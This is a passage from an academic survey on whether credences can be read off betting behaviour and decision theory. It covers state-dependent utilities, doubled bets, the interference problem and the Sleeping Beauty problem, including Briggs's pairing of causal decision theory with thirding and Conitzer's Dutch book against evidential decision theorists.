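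This freedom disappears if some prospects are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad. If k were positive, a bad enough prospect would get a negative probability, and if k were negative, a good enough prospect would. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, expresses the condition geometrically. The probabilities are unique when multiples of P are the only combinations of P and P · V that are positive for every proposition. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions that comparative judgements of probability can also secure uniqueness. In the coin example, one such judgement is enough. If she finds heads and tails equally likely, (1 + k)/2 must be 1/2, so k is 0.

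The freedom also doesn't affect a coin that she has no stake in. If heads and tails are each worth 0 to her, the factor 1 + V(X)/2 is 1 and both probabilities stay at 1/2. Suppose she hasn't decided whether to take the bet, and declining is worth 0. With the original numbers, her credence in heads is 1/2 whether she bets or not, but with the new numbers it is 1/2 given that she declines and 3/4 given that she bets. The observer therefore can't tell from her preferences whether she considers the coin independent of her bet or treats betting as a sign of heads. He can rule out the 3/4 if he knows that she is certain the coin is fair, has no inadmissible evidence and follows the Principal Principle, but that principle is a rule about belief that he didn't get from her choices.

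### What a dollar is worth on heads

Savage's theorem seems to exclude the 3/4, since only one probability function fits. But *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that this uniqueness depends on an implicit assumption that the utility of an outcome is the same in every state. Take any ticket that pays x dollars on heads and y dollars on tails. If the woman has a credence of 1/2 in heads and values every dollar equally, the ticket's expected utility is

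1/2 · x + 1/2 · y = 3/4 · (2/3 · x) + 1/4 · (2 · y)

The right-hand side describes someone who is 75% confident of heads and values a dollar at 2/3 if the coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails. She would make the same choices among tickets.

Inferring a credence from choices requires a constant outcome, one that is worth the same however a coin lands. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argue in *State-Dependent Utilities* that there are often several reasonable candidates, even if a dollar seems the obvious one, and that the "unique" probability can change with the candidate. For example, suppose a casino will exchange each of its tokens for $3 if the coin lands heads and for $1 if it lands tails. A woman who cares only about dollars and has a credence of 1/2 in heads will value a token payable only on heads at $1.50 and a token payable only on tails at $0.50. An observer who treats a dollar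 as constant infers that her credence in heads is 1/2, while one who treats a token as constant infers 3/4.

Schervish and colleagues also prove that an observer could find a unique answer with a new kind of hypothetical act, in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state. In the coin case, he could ask the woman to compare a dollar with heads and a dollar with tails, with neither outcome left to the original toss. If she is indifferent, a dollar is worth the same to her in both states and her credence is 1/2. But nobody can offer her this choice about a coin that has already landed, so he has to ask what she would prefer instead of watching what she does.

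This holds whether the woman follows CDT, EDT or TDT. The coin is independent of her choice, so each ticket has the same expected utility under all three formulas, and under any of them her choices are compatible with a credence of either 1/2 or 3/4.

### A bet that doubles on tails

Betting odds can also differ from credence when the observer knows exactly what a dollar is worth to someone. Suppose a woman can buy a ticket on heads at a price of p dollars, and the ticket pays $1 if she wins. If the coin lands tails, the seller automatically doubles the bet, so that she has bought two losing tickets. With a credence of 1/2 in heads, she breaks even when

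1/2 · (1 − p) − 1/2 · 2p = 0

so her fair price is 1/3 of a dollar. If the seller doubled the bet on heads instead, her fair price would be 2/3. She knows the rules in both games and believes nothing unusual about the coin. Followers of all three theories would name the same prices.

Bradley and Leitgeb describe more elaborate cases of this sort in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*. In one, someone will offer you a bet on a fair coin that has just landed. The money is real if the coin landed tails, but if it landed heads, somebody has replaced your notes and the bookmaker's with perfect forgeries. You know about this arrangement but can't tell the notes apart, so the offer gives you no information about the coin and your credence in heads should stay at 1/2. You still shouldn't bet on heads at any odds, because you can lose real money but can win only fake money.

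In their other case, you get two real offers to bet on heads if the coin landed tails. If it landed heads, you get one real offer and hallucinate another, and you can't tell which is which. Bradley and Leitgeb give each of four possibilities a probability of 1/4: the first real offer on tails, the second real offer on tails, the real offer on heads and the hallucination. Accepting a bet at even odds with a stake of s then has an expected value of

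1/4 · (−s) + 1/4 · (−s) + 1/4 · s + 1/4 · 0 = −s/4

The fair price of a $1 ticket is again 1/3, and followers of CDT and EDT can agree on it. If you count only the offer in front of you, buying at price p gives you a 1/4 probability of gaining 1 − p and a 1/2 probability of losing p. If you assume you will respond to both offers alike, buying gives you a 1/2 probability of gaining 1 − p and a 1/2 probability of losing 2p. Either way, you break even at p = 1/3.

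Bradley and Leitgeb trace all these results to a correlation between the outcome and the size or existence of the bet. They wrote the paper to answer a betting argument about Sleeping Beauty, and conclude that the usual rule linking credences to bets needs an exception for bettors who can't see how large their bet is.

A defender of betting odds could correctly object that the doubled ticket isn't a bet at 1/3. At that price, the woman gains 2/3 of a dollar on heads and loses 2/3 on tails, which is an even bet, and someone who accepts even bets on heads has a credence of 1/2. In general, if her fair price is p and the bet doubles on tails, her credence is 2p/(1 + p). But an observer can use this formula only if he knows how the seller treats losing tickets and that the woman knows it too, so he has to know some of her beliefs before he can infer others from her price.

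### Is credence a disposition to bet?

The strictest betting account, which Levi's argument about act credences assumed, identifies a person's credence with the rate at which she is disposed to bet. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, object that whether she accepts a bet depends on the credence she would have *if someone offered it to her*, which may not be her credence now. In the simple example that begins Bradley and Leitgeb's forgery case, someone will offer you a bet on heads only if the coin has landed tails. Your credence in heads before any offer is 1/2, but an offer would make you nearly certain of tails, so you are disposed to refuse the bet at any odds.

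According to *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, a person's credence in a proposition can also differ from her credence that it would be true if she bet on it. A follower of CDT cares about what would happen if she bet, while a follower of EDT cares about the probability given that she bets. In the game where 90% of bettors see tails although the coin is fair, a follower of EDT would pay at most 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads, while a follower of CDT who uses ordinary chances would pay up to 50 cents.

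On the strict betting account, these two people have credences of 0.1 and 0.5 in heads despite having the same evidence, so credence depends on decision theory by definition. But neither number has to match their credence in heads before they decide. If each is 50% confident that they will bet, each has an unconditional credence of 0.3 in heads. A defender could restrict the account to bets that don't interfere with the person's beliefs. But identifying those bets requires knowing what the person believes about the coin given the offer and given the bet, which makes the definition of belief circular.

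Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek make a more basic criticism in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences. He is confident of some things and doubtful of others, but he isn't disposed to bet on any of them because he doesn't want to win. If such a monk is possible, credences can't be betting dispositions or whatever a representation theorem extracts from preferences. The bets he would make if he came to want money might not reflect his current credences, because acquiring that desire could change his beliefs too.

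A more modest view is that a person's credences are whatever probabilities best represent her preferences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) deny that representation theorems can define credences in this way. The coin example supports them, since a representation with a credence of 1/2 and one with 3/4 can both fit every preference the woman has. One response is that there is then no fact about which credence is hers. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* holds instead that representations can determine the same preferences and still differ psychologically. A woman who thinks heads and tails equally likely seems to differ from one who expects heads and dreads tails, even if the two would always make the same choices.

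Eriksson and Hájek treat credence as a basic concept that we can't define in terms of choice. On their view, bets are evidence about a person's credences, and an observer needs a decision theory to interpret that evidence. If he wrongly assumes that the woman who pays at most 10 cents follows CDT, he will misjudge her credence in heads, but his mistake won't change it.

This leaves open what makes her credence 0.5 and not 0.6. *Measurement of Subjective Probability* distinguishes approaches that explain such numbers by preferences and choices from *epistemic* approaches, which explain them by relations among beliefs. A coin is an easy case for an epistemic approach. If the woman is exactly as confident of heads as of tails and is certain that one of them will come up, her credence in each is 0.5, however she would bet.

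## Sleeping Beauty: the argument that decision theory settles the credence

In the *Sleeping Beauty problem*, researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it, so every waking seems the same to her. Beauty knows all this on Sunday. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes up?

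*Thirders* answer 1/3 and *halfers* answer 1/2. Most published positions are thirder, according to *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026). Most arguments on either side concern what Beauty's evidence supports. But Briggs argued in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (2009) that followers of CDT should be thirders and followers of EDT should be halfers. Briggs's argument is an explicit version of the normative claim, because it makes the right credence depend on the right decision theory.

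### The arguments for 1/3 and for 1/2

When Beauty wakes up, it could be Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. The two tails possibilities belong to the same world and differ only in where Beauty is in time, so her uncertainty is partly self-locating.

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, argued that Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails are equally likely. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she should give Monday and Tuesday equal credence, because the two days would seem the same to her and the same facts about the world would hold on both. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2. The researchers don't need the result until Tuesday, so they could toss the coin after the Monday waking, and Elga holds that the timing shouldn't affect her credence. If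 they do toss it later, the fair coin hasn't been tossed yet when she considers it, so she should give heads 1/2. Monday after heads is therefore as likely as Monday after tails, and each of the three possibilities gets 1/3.

Thirders also appeal to frequencies. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads. Halfers answer that this counts wakings when it should count tosses. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, compares the argument to a game that pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails. About a third of the winnings come from heads, but that doesn't make heads less likely than tails.

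David Lewis defended 1/2 in a 2001 reply to Elga. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, when she already knew that she would wake up at least once. Lewis argued that waking up therefore gives her no new evidence about the coin, so her credence should stay at 1/2. He divided the other half equally between the two tails wakings, giving each 1/4. Frank Arntzenius pointed out that the argument for staying at 1/2 also needs the premise that she has not lost any relevant information since Sunday.

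Elga agrees that Beauty learns nothing new about what the world is like, but he thinks her credence should change because her place in time has become relevant to the coin. On waking, her credence in heads is 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday. Since she gives Monday a credence of 2/3, her overall credence in heads is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0, or 1/3.

Lewis's answer has an awkward consequence. If the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday, she can rule out Tuesday, to which she had assigned a credence of 1/4. Her credence in heads then rises to 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. The Principal Principle would require 1/2 unless the news that it is Monday is inadmissible evidence, as Lewis thought it was.

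### The Halfer Rule and the Thirder Rule

Bayesians normally update by *conditionalisation*. When a person learns E, her new credence in A is her old credence in A given E. This works badly for beliefs about the time. Someone who is certain that it is noon, and then sees a clock showing 12:01, has learned something to which she gave credence 0. If conditional credences are ratios, she had no credence in anything given that it was 12:01.

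Briggs avoids this problem by dividing a person's opinions into two parts. The first, Cᵤ, is an ordinary credence function over possible worlds that leaves out where she is in them. She updates it by conditionalisation. The second, N, counts the places in each world where she might be, for all she knows. When Beauty wakes, Cᵤ is 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails, while N is 1 for heads and 2 for tails.

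The *Halfer Rule* ignores the count. Her credence in a world W is simply

C(W) = Cᵤ(W)

Under the *Thirder Rule*, she multiplies by the count and then rescales so that her credences sum to 1:

C(W) = N(W) · Cᵤ(W) / Σ N(W*) · Cᵤ(W*)

where the sum runs over all the worlds she considers possible. For Beauty, the Thirder Rule gives heads a credence of (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/2), which is 1/3. If the researchers woke her 100 times after tails, it would give 1/101, while the Halfer Rule would still give 1/2. Neither rule tells her how to divide her credence in tails between the wakings, though she can add Elga's principle that wakings which seem the same to her in the same world are equally likely.

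Once Beauty learns that it is Monday, she could be in only one place in each world, so both rules give a credence of 1/2 in heads. A follower of the Halfer Rule is therefore a *double halfer*, someone whose credence in heads is 1/2 both before and after the news. Lewis disagrees with her about the credence after the news.

She also avoids a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a person would accept one by one, knowing the whole arrangement, although together they guarantee her a loss. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, offered one in support of 1/3, and it works against Lewis's version of halfing. In round numbers, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet on Sunday that costs her $15 on heads and wins her $15 on tails. On Monday, after she has learned what day it is, he offers her a bet that wins her $10 on heads and costs her $20 on tails. With a credence of 2/3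 in heads, she values the second bet at

2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $20 = $0

so she will take it if he adds a few cents. She then loses about $5 whichever way the coin landed. There is only one bet after the announcement, so she can't escape by switching between CDT and EDT. But the book doesn't touch a double halfer, for whom the Monday bet is worth −$5.

### Bets that repeat after tails

A bookmaker who wants to test the credence Beauty has *before* anyone tells her the day has to offer her bets when she may be waking for the second time. He also must not exploit her ignorance of the arrangement. Briggs gives the example of a bookmaker who sells $5 tickets that pay $10 if the buyer is right about the weather. He sells tickets on rain only when it will stay dry, and tickets on dry weather only when it will rain. Someone with a credence of 1/2 in rain might buy one and lose, even though nothing is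 wrong with her credence.

Joseph Halpern proposed a book against thirders that has this fault. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins her $15 on heads and costs her $15 on tails. When she wakes up, she is offered another that costs her $20 on heads and wins her $10 on tails. If she takes the later bet only once, she loses $5 overall however the coin lands. But if she knows that the bookmaker offers it only on Mondays, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in heads then rises to 1/2, which makes the bet worth −$5 to her, so she declines. If he offers it at every waking, then after tails she wins it twice and ends up $5 ahead.

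Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, avoided the problem by having the bookmaker sleep and wake under the same conditions as Beauty. Since the bookmaker doesn't know what day it is either, he has to offer the same bet whenever they wake up. Hitchcock used this arrangement in a book against halfers:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Bet at each waking | +$10 | −$10 |
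| Total for the week | −$5 | −$5 |

Beauty makes the waking bet once after heads and twice after tails. On Sunday, everyone agrees that heads and tails are equally likely, so the Sunday bet is fair. The waking bet also looks fair to a halfer, who thinks she is equally likely to win or lose $10. Adding a few cents to each bet would persuade her to take both, and she would lose almost $5 however the coin landed.

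Arntzenius had already seen in 2002 that a halfer would accept such a bet only if she followed CDT. A follower of EDT asks what she should expect given that she accepts now. If the coin landed tails, she also makes this choice on another day, in the same state of mind, so she expects to accept then too. Tails would therefore cost her $20:

V(accept) = 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $20 = −$5

If she declines now, she expects to decline on the other day as well, which is worth $0. So she declines.

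For a follower of CDT, what she does on the other day is part of the dependency hypothesis, because her present choice has no influence on it. Let d be her credence that the coin landed tails and that she accepts on the other day. Then

U(accept) = 1/2 × $10 − d × $20 − (1/2 − d) × $10 = −$10d

U(decline) = −d × $10 = −$10d

The two options are equally good for every value of d, so a few cents are enough to make her accept.

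Briggs then constructed a book that works the other way round, against thirders who follow EDT:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$15 | −$15 |
| Bet at each waking | −$20 | +$5 |
| Total for the week | −$5 | −$5 |

A thirder who follows EDT counts $10 for tails, because she expects to win $5 on each of two days. She values accepting at 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10, which is $0, so again she will accept if offered a few cents more. A thirder who follows CDT counts only the $5 that she can win now. She values accepting at 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $5, or about −$3.33 compared with declining.

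The table shows how much better or worse it is to accept each waking bet than to decline it:

| | Heads +$10, tails −$10 | Heads −$20, tails +$5 |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer, CDT | $0: accepts for a few cents | −$7.50: declines |
| Thirder, CDT | −$3.33: declines | −$3.33: declines |
| Halfer, EDT | −$5: declines | −$5: declines |
| Thirder, EDT | −$10: declines | $0: accepts for a few cents |

The two who decline both bets hold different credences and follow different decision theories. A thirder gives tails more weight because she could be in either of two tails wakings, while a follower of EDT does so because she expects to bet on both days. Someone who is both a thirder and a follower of EDT counts the second bet twice, and someone who is neither gives it too little weight.

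### Why two of the pairings are safe

Briggs proved that thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are immune to every Dutch book of this kind, not only to these two. Suppose a waking bet gains Beauty h on heads and t on tails, where either number may be negative. A thirder who follows CDT accepts it if h/3 + 2t/3 is positive. A halfer who follows EDT accepts it if h/2 + 2t/2 is positive. Both conditions reduce to

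h + 2t > 0

which Briggs calls betting at *thirder odds*. By contrast, a halfer who follows CDT requires only that h + t be positive, and a thirder who follows EDT requires that h + 4t be positive.

In Beauty's case, it is easy to see why thirder odds are safe. Let the Sunday bet gain her a on heads and b on tails. She accepts it if a + b is positive. Her total for the week is a + h on heads and b + 2t on tails, and these two totals add up to

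(a + b) + (h + 2t)

Both brackets are positive, so at least one of the totals is positive too. However many bets the bookmaker combines, he can't make her lose on both heads and tails. Bets he offers after telling her it is Monday don't help him either. Both rules then give heads a credence of 1/2, so she accepts only bets whose two payoffs have a positive sum.

The general proof compares the bettor with an imaginary bettor who bets only once in each world, for prizes multiplied by the number of times the real bettor can expect to bet. Paul Teller had shown in 1973 that someone who bets once, has coherent credences and updates by conditionalisation can't be Dutch-booked. Briggs shows that any Dutch book against the real bettor would yield one against the imaginary bettor, so the real bettor can't be Dutch-booked either.

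The theorem assumes that Beauty is certain she will bet the same way at every waking that seems the same to her, that her accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin, and that accepting a bet causes no gain or loss beyond its payoff. Briggs defends the first assumption on the grounds that Beauty has the same beliefs, desires and decision procedure at each waking. A follower of EDT relies heavily on this assumption. If she thought that her choice today was no evidence about her choice on the other day, she would value the bets as a follower of CDT does, and if she were also a halfer, she would take Hitchcock's bets.

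Briggs concludes that followers of CDT should adopt the Thirder Rule and followers of EDT the Halfer Rule. An argument about the accuracy of beliefs, also from Briggs, supports the same pairing. Someone already sure that the answer is 1/3 could reverse the argument and treat it as a reason to follow CDT. Either way, Beauty would have to check that her credence and her decision theory fit together before settling on both.

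### Is the halfer who loses money irrational?

In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that a halfer who follows CDT will lose money but denies that this shows any fault in her. In the paper's example, Beauty can pay $40 at each waking for a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. The payoffs are the same as in the game with two boxes and a clone, with Beauty on the other day in place of the clone. As in that game, buying is better whatever she does on the other day, but she can expect to lose money if she buys on both days.

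Schwarz argues against the view that Beauty should decline. Suppose declining is rational. Beauty is rational, so she knows that she declines on any other day. If she bought the ticket now, she would have only one ticket, worth 1/2 × $60 − 1/2 × $40, or +$10. So if declining were rational, buying would be better. She would do best if she could ensure that she never bought a ticket, but her present choice can't ensure that.

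A reader objected that the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma are different people who don't care about each other's winnings, while Beauty bears all the losses herself. Schwarz answered that the payoffs already include her losses on the other day, and that a dilemma with the same payoffs calls for the same choice, whoever the other player is. The reader conceded that CDT recommends buying the ticket, but took this as a reason to reject CDT.

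A Dutch book is usually meant to show that someone values the same thing in two ways, and it is doubtful that Hitchcock's book shows this. On Sunday, a halfer who follows CDT values a policy of accepting the waking bet every time at 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $20, or −$5, so she would pay up to $5 to stop the bookmaker from offering the bet. When she wakes up, she values a single acceptance at $0. She can value the two differently without being inconsistent, because a policy is not the same thing as a single act. A thirder who follows CDT also values them differently, at −$5 for the policy on Sunday and −$3.33 for the act on waking. Because both values are negative, she rejects the bet and avoids the loss.

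The game with the clone also gives us reason to doubt that the loss is a reason to change one's credence. A player who follows CDT would avoid the loss there if her credence in heads were 1/3, since opening her box would then have an expected value of 1/3 × $60 − 2/3 × $40, or about −$6.67, relative to leaving it closed. But nobody would tell her to believe that a fair coin has probably landed tails just to avoid a loss that comes from following CDT.

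Briggs has two possible replies. First, the immunity theorem doesn't apply to the clone game, because part of the player's loss comes from what someone else does. Second, people disagree about what the evidence supports in Beauty's case, but not in the clone game. If the evidence leaves the choice between two rules open, a sure loss from following one could be a reason to prefer the other. The second reply is better, but it succeeds only if Elga's and Lewis's arguments both fail.

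### Odds that don't follow credence

In *Beauty, Odds, and Credence*, Yamada argues that Beauty's fair betting odds do not depend on her credence. Suppose that at every waking she can stake $1 on heads, and wins a profit of k dollars if she is right. Yamada gives two arguments that the fair profit is $2, neither of which uses her credence on waking. First, in a long series of experiments, she would win k dollars in about half of them and lose $2 in the others, so she would break even only if k is 2. Second, if k had any other value, a bookmaker could combine these bets with one made on Sunday to guarantee her a loss.

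Yamada argues that halfers can accept these odds and keep their credence of 1/2. Like the woman whose ticket on heads was doubled if the coin landed tails, Beauty loses twice if she loses at all, so she should demand a profit of $2. Bradley and Leitgeb defended halfers in a similar way, but Yamada points out that an ordinary subsidy or tax is enough to make fair odds differ from credence. If the government refunded half of every losing stake, a fair profit on a $1 bet on an ordinary coin would be 50 cents. Draper and Pust found Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism of Hitchcock unconvincing, but had serious worries of their own about his argument.

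Yamada calculates the fair profit on a $1 stake in several ways:

| Bet and method | Thirder | Lewis | Double halfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking bet, counting only the present bet | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Waking bet, counting the bets on both days | $4 | $2 | $2 |
| Waking bet, counting both days but supposing it is Monday | $2 | $1 | $2 |
| Bet made after learning that it is Monday | $1 | $0.50 | $1 |

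The fair profits are $2 for the waking bet and $1 for the bet made after learning that it is Monday. The calculation that supposes it is Monday is based on the idea that Beauty has already lost if it is Tuesday, so only a bet on Monday can improve her prospects. Double halfers get the right figure whenever they count the bets on both days, and they also get it on Monday. Yamada counts this in their favour but doesn't consider it decisive, because they still have to explain why Beauty shouldn't conditionalise when she learns the day.

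Thirders get $2 for the waking bet if they follow CDT and count only the present bet. But Yamada argues that they can't then cite the sure loss as a reason to be thirders. The loss comes from adding up bets on several days, and Beauty's choice today doesn't cause her to bet on the others. In Newcomb's problem, followers of CDT dismiss the one-boxers' greater wealth because two-boxing doesn't cause the opaque box to be empty. To be consistent, they should also ignore correlated losses in Sleeping Beauty. Yamada therefore says that thirders who escape the Dutch book by following CDT are making a happy mistake.

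This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use Briggs's theorem to persuade a follower of CDT. A partial answer is that on Sunday, the follower's choice of how to bet later in the week would influence all the bets that follow, so she can care about their total. She would then have reason to want to wake up as a thirder. But she would have the same kind of reason to want to believe in heads if someone offered her $1,000 for believing in it, and nobody would count that offer as evidence for heads.

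### Rejecting CDT to keep 1/2

Zhang accepts that CDT leads a halfer to take the bets in Hitchcock's book and concludes that CDT is the wrong theory for this problem. One of Zhang's objections is that CDT normally applies when the factors outside a person's control are already fixed, as the contents of the boxes are in Newcomb's problem. If it is Monday, Beauty hasn't yet made her Tuesday choice. But Lewis's version of CDT requires only that her present act not influence those factors, whenever they occur. Beauty will have forgotten Monday's choice by Tuesday, so CDT can treat Tuesday's choice like any other event she doesn't affect on Monday.

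Zhang also denies that the loss is sure. If Beauty follows CDT and is certain that she would accept on the other day, the waking bet has a negative expected value whether or not she accepts it now. With a sweetener of e dollars in each payoff, accepting is worth −$5 + 1.5e, which is positive only if e is more than about $3.33. So she should refuse to take part, or ask the researchers to stop the experiment when she first hears of the bet. This may be sensible advice, but it gives Beauty a third option, and Hitchcock's argument is about what a follower of CDT would choose when she has only two.

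In a third objection, the researchers wake Beauty 100 times after tails. A halfer who follows CDT would accept the bet each time and could lose $1,000, while one who follows EDT would decline. Zhang thinks this would make Beauty less confident in CDT. She could indeed lose more money by following it, but Schwarz could give the same answer as before, because each acceptance still looks fair when Beauty considers only its effects. Zhang also grants that Beauty would be more likely to choose differently on different days over 100 wakings, which would weaken the correlation that a follower of EDT relies on.

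Zhang argues that the correct credence is 1/2 because EDT suits the problem better. This adopts Briggs's pairing of EDT with 1/2 and adds a view about which decision theory is right. Zhang also defends 1/2 against Elga's argument on grounds separate from betting. If the researchers toss the coin on Sunday, Beauty can't conclude from learning that it is Monday that the coin is still untossed, so Zhang thinks she has no reason to return to 1/2.

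### Is immunity to loss evidence about the coin?

The betting records of people who avoid sure losses can't settle which credence is right. A thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT accept the same waking bets, those for which h + 2t is positive, so they win and lose the same amounts however the coin lands. You can't tell from their bets alone which of them has a credence of 1/3, just as you can't tell someone who is 75% confident of heads from someone who values dollars differently on heads and tails. A sure loss shows that a credence and a decision theory work badly together, but not which of the two to change.

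Several arguments about Beauty's credence don't involve bets. Elga notes that his argument doesn't depend on betting. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, argues that thirding satisfies the standard principles of Bayesian updating once one represents the problem correctly, and that this is why thirders can avoid Dutch books. If so, avoiding Dutch books is a by-product of responding properly to evidence.

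Ackermans offers a new argument of this kind, aimed at halfers who agree with Lewis. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, before the researchers wake her or let her sleep on. During the dream she doesn't know what day it is, and nothing in it depends on the coin, so her credence in heads should still be 1/2. If she also finds Monday and Tuesday equally likely, each of the four combinations of day and coin result gets 1/4. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out the combination of Tuesday and heads. Three equally likely combinations remain, and only one includes heads, so her credence in heads should be 1/3.

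A halfer could object that the original Beauty doesn't dream, or that nobody reasons properly while dreaming. Ackermans replies that the usual description of the problem doesn't rule out dreams. Double halfers could instead appeal to the Halfer Rule, which doesn't allow Beauty to lower her credence in heads merely because she has ruled out one time in the heads world. To show that this is implausible, Ackermans imagines that you have no idea which day of June it is. Someone tosses a coin and will kill you in five seconds if it lands heads, unless it is June 1. If you survive, you should be nearly certain of tails. Conditionalisation gives heads a credence of 1/31, but Ackermans says that the rule a halfer needs would leave it at 1/2.

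The comparison doesn't quite work against the Halfer Rule as Briggs states it. In the June case, the coin is tossed on only one date, and each possible date corresponds to a different possible world. Surviving rules out 29 of the 30 possible worlds in which the coin landed heads, so a follower of the Halfer Rule also arrives at 1/31. Beauty's dreams differ because the same heads world contains both Monday's dream and Tuesday's. Neither CDT nor EDT determines whether she should treat the two cases alike, which is a question about self-locating evidence.

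If decision theory settled Beauty's credence, an argument about Newcomb's problem could change it. Suppose she wakes up as a thirder who follows CDT, and remembers a paper that convinces her to switch to EDT. On Briggs's view, she should now raise her credence in heads from 1/3 to 1/2, although she has learned nothing about the coin, the day or the researchers. Someone who accepts the pairing can answer that people sometimes change their credences without learning any new facts, when they find out that they have been using the wrong rule. But in the usual cases, such as correcting a mistake in arithmetic, the old credence was wrong whatever one's decision theory, whereas Beauty would have to believe that 1/3 was wrong because of how she should bet.

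## Whether the pairing of credence and decision theory holds up

Briggs's proof that causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe from sure losses assumes that all of Beauty's wakings seem the same to her. Michael Titelbaum's *Technicolor Beauty* drops that assumption. The researchers run the usual experiment, but also toss a second coin to decide whether Beauty sees red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. The order of the colours is independent of the first coin. But if she sees red, she can rule out the world in which the first coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. Three of four equally likely worlds remain, and only one of them has heads, so the Halfer Rule lowers her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Seeing blue would have the same effect. Briggs counted this instability against halfing, but not as part of the betting argument.

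In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) describes a similar case in which followers of EDT accept bets that guarantee a loss, whether they are halfers or thirders.

### White, black and grey rooms

In Conitzer's case, the researchers wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, and she forgets Monday's waking. On Monday a fair coin decides whether her room is white or black. A second fair coin, with sides marked "grey" and "opposite", decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

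Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with a grey room to follow on Tuesday, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room on Monday. Each of these three worlds contains exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders both give each world a credence of 1/3. Her credence that the second coin landed opposite is therefore 2/3. The same holds if she wakes in a black room.

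A bookmaker offers her two bets. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a ticket that pays 42 if the second coin lands grey. Then, whenever she wakes up in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket that pays 33 if it landed opposite. The table shows what she gains if she accepts every bet:

| Rooms on Monday and Tuesday | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
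| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday bet | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday bet | none | +9 | +9 | none |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Followers of both theories accept the early bet, which is worth 21 − 20, or +1. In a white room, a follower of CDT values the second ticket at 2/3 × 33 − 24, or −2, so she declines it and avoids the loss. A follower of EDT also considers what she does in the black room. Nothing distinguishes the two colours except their names, so if she accepts now, she expects to accept there too. If the coin landed opposite, she would gain 9 twice:

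V(accept) = 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4

If she declines now, she expects to decline in the black room as well, which is worth 0. She therefore accepts in both rooms and loses 2 however the coins landed.

Before the experiment, she would have valued a policy of accepting the later bet at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24, or −3. She values it more highly after waking in a white room, because this rules out the world with a black Monday and a grey Tuesday, the only world where accepting in a black room loses her money. As Conitzer puts it, she judges the bet from a biased selection of black-room wakings.

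In the original problem, EDT's double counting after tails makes up for the halfer's lower credence in tails. Conitzer, speaking for the causal thirder, calls these two mistakes that cancel out. Here the evidential theorist still counts the bet twice, but no lower credence offsets the double counting, because halfers and thirders have the same credences.

### Is a choice in a white room evidence about a black one?

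The loss depends on Beauty treating her choice in one room as evidence about her choice in a room of the other colour. If she treated it as evidence only about rooms of the same colour, the ticket would be worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24, or −2, and she would decline. The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Let s be her credence that she accepts in the black room given that she accepts now, minus her credence that she accepts there given that she declines now. Accepting is better than declining by 6s − 2, so she takes the bet if s is more than 1/3.

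Conitzer considers a Beauty who denies that her decisions in white and black rooms are correlated. She might have reason to if a brain scan had shown that she uses a separate part of her brain to decide in each. But we could equally suppose that the scan showed no influence of room colour, and the argument needs only one such case. Even without a scan, he thinks her decision in one room is evidence about her decision in the other. Similarly, if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of some relevant difference between the two sides.

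A halfer could instead try to escape by changing her credences. Some halfers treat their present waking as a random draw from all the wakings in the actual world. In Technicolor Beauty, this restores a credence of 1/2 in heads, but with coloured rooms it still gives 1/3 to each world, because every world contains two wakings. She could also leave grey-room wakings out of the draw. A world with a grey Tuesday would then contain only one relevant waking, and her credence in grey would be 1/2. An evidential theorist would value the ticket at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24, or −3, and decline. Conitzer replies that it is hard to justify leaving out the grey rooms except on the grounds that nobody offers bets in them, and that the halfer's credences shouldn't depend on the details of the bets.

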